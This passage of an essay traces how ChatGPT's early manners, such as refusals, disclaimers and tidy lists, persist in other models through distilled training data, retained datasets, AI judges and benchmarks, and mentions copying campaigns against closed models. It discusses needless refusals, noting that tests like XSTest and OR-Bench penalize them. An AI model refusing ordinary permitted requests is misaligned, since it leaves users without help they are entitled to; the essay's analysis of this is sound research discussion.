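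In 2023, Hartford objected that open models had inherited ChatGPT's refusals. Anthropic now has the opposite concern, that copied models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, and *Adversarial Distillation*, a briefing from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, raises it too. Both could be right about their own cases. Vicuna's developers trained it on general conversations, which included many refusals, while the campaigns of 2026 sought answers about programming and reasoning. Even Vicuna refused less often than ChatGPT, so using ChatGPT's stock phrases did not make it as cautious.

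The new defenses are unlikely to affect manners directly because they protect hidden reasoning, which is valuable for teaching skills. OpenAI trained two copies of one model on its own model's programming and security work, giving one the full reasoning and the other only summaries. At the largest reasoning budget, the copy trained on full reasoning scored 36.0 percent on one cybersecurity test and 38.4 percent on another, compared with 26.2 and 30.6 percent for the copy trained on summaries. The copy trained on summaries did better on the first test when both had a much smaller reasoning budget. But how GPT-6.2 declines a request or balances an argument is visible in its ordinary answers. Banning accounts makes these answers harder to collect in bulk but doesn't remove the collections already online.

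If the restrictions hold, developers will probably train on the outputs of open-weight models more often than on old ChatGPT conversations. Newer models write better answers, and their licenses often allow this use. Sequoia Capital points out that Thinking Machines could legally use Kimi's text but not Claude's or GPT's. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers were already building products on Chinese models in July 2026. This practice would most likely spread Chinese companies' own defaults, along with any they took earlier from American models.

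### What could hold a default in place

Training data can stay in use after the model that generated it has been replaced. Teknium and colleagues kept a significant portion of the Hermes 3 data when they trained Hermes 4, to preserve continuity in what the model could do. The new mixture had about 5 million examples, including 1.6 million without reasoning traces. Replacing old answers might break something that works, but keeping them also preserves the habits of the model that generated them. How much this helps ChatGPT's defaults last depends on how much of the retained data came from OpenAI's models. The evidence is more direct for Olmo 3, because one version's training mixture still included answers from GPT-3.5.

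The continued use of ShareGPT and UltraChat in research also keeps ChatGPT's old answers in circulation, though mainly in laboratory models.

Judges and benchmarks can preserve a style even when none of the original text is reused. When Teknium and colleagues generated data for Hermes 4, a judge model checked each answer against a list that usually included style and tone. They had a model revise each failed answer until it passed or reached the limit on attempts, and they discarded those that still failed. Any style the judge consistently favored would become more common in the data, whichever model wrote the answers. They always used different models as judge and writer, because models can favor their own writing, but this doesn't help if both learned the same style from a common teacher. They also trained Hermes 4 on the judge's outputs, so a later developer who used Hermes 4 as a judge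 might pass on the same preferences.

Using GPT-4 as a judge could help ChatGPT's long, orderly answers survive, since it rated ChatGPT's answers slightly more favorably than human raters did in the Berkeley experiment. But training on GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback made Bhatia and colleagues' student models less neutral on political topics. Tests such as XSTest and OR-Bench count needless refusals against a model. Developers who want good scores today therefore have reason to keep ChatGPT's tidy lists but abandon its early refusals.

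Users' expectations are the hardest of these to measure. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. A familiar manner can therefore be hard to remove. But the model they missed was much friendlier than the ChatGPT of 2022, whose formal disclaimers people had mostly mocked. An experiment could test whether users now expect every assistant to apologize before refusing or to present both sides of an argument. People would use otherwise identical assistants with and without these habits for several weeks, and researchers would record which ones they kept using.
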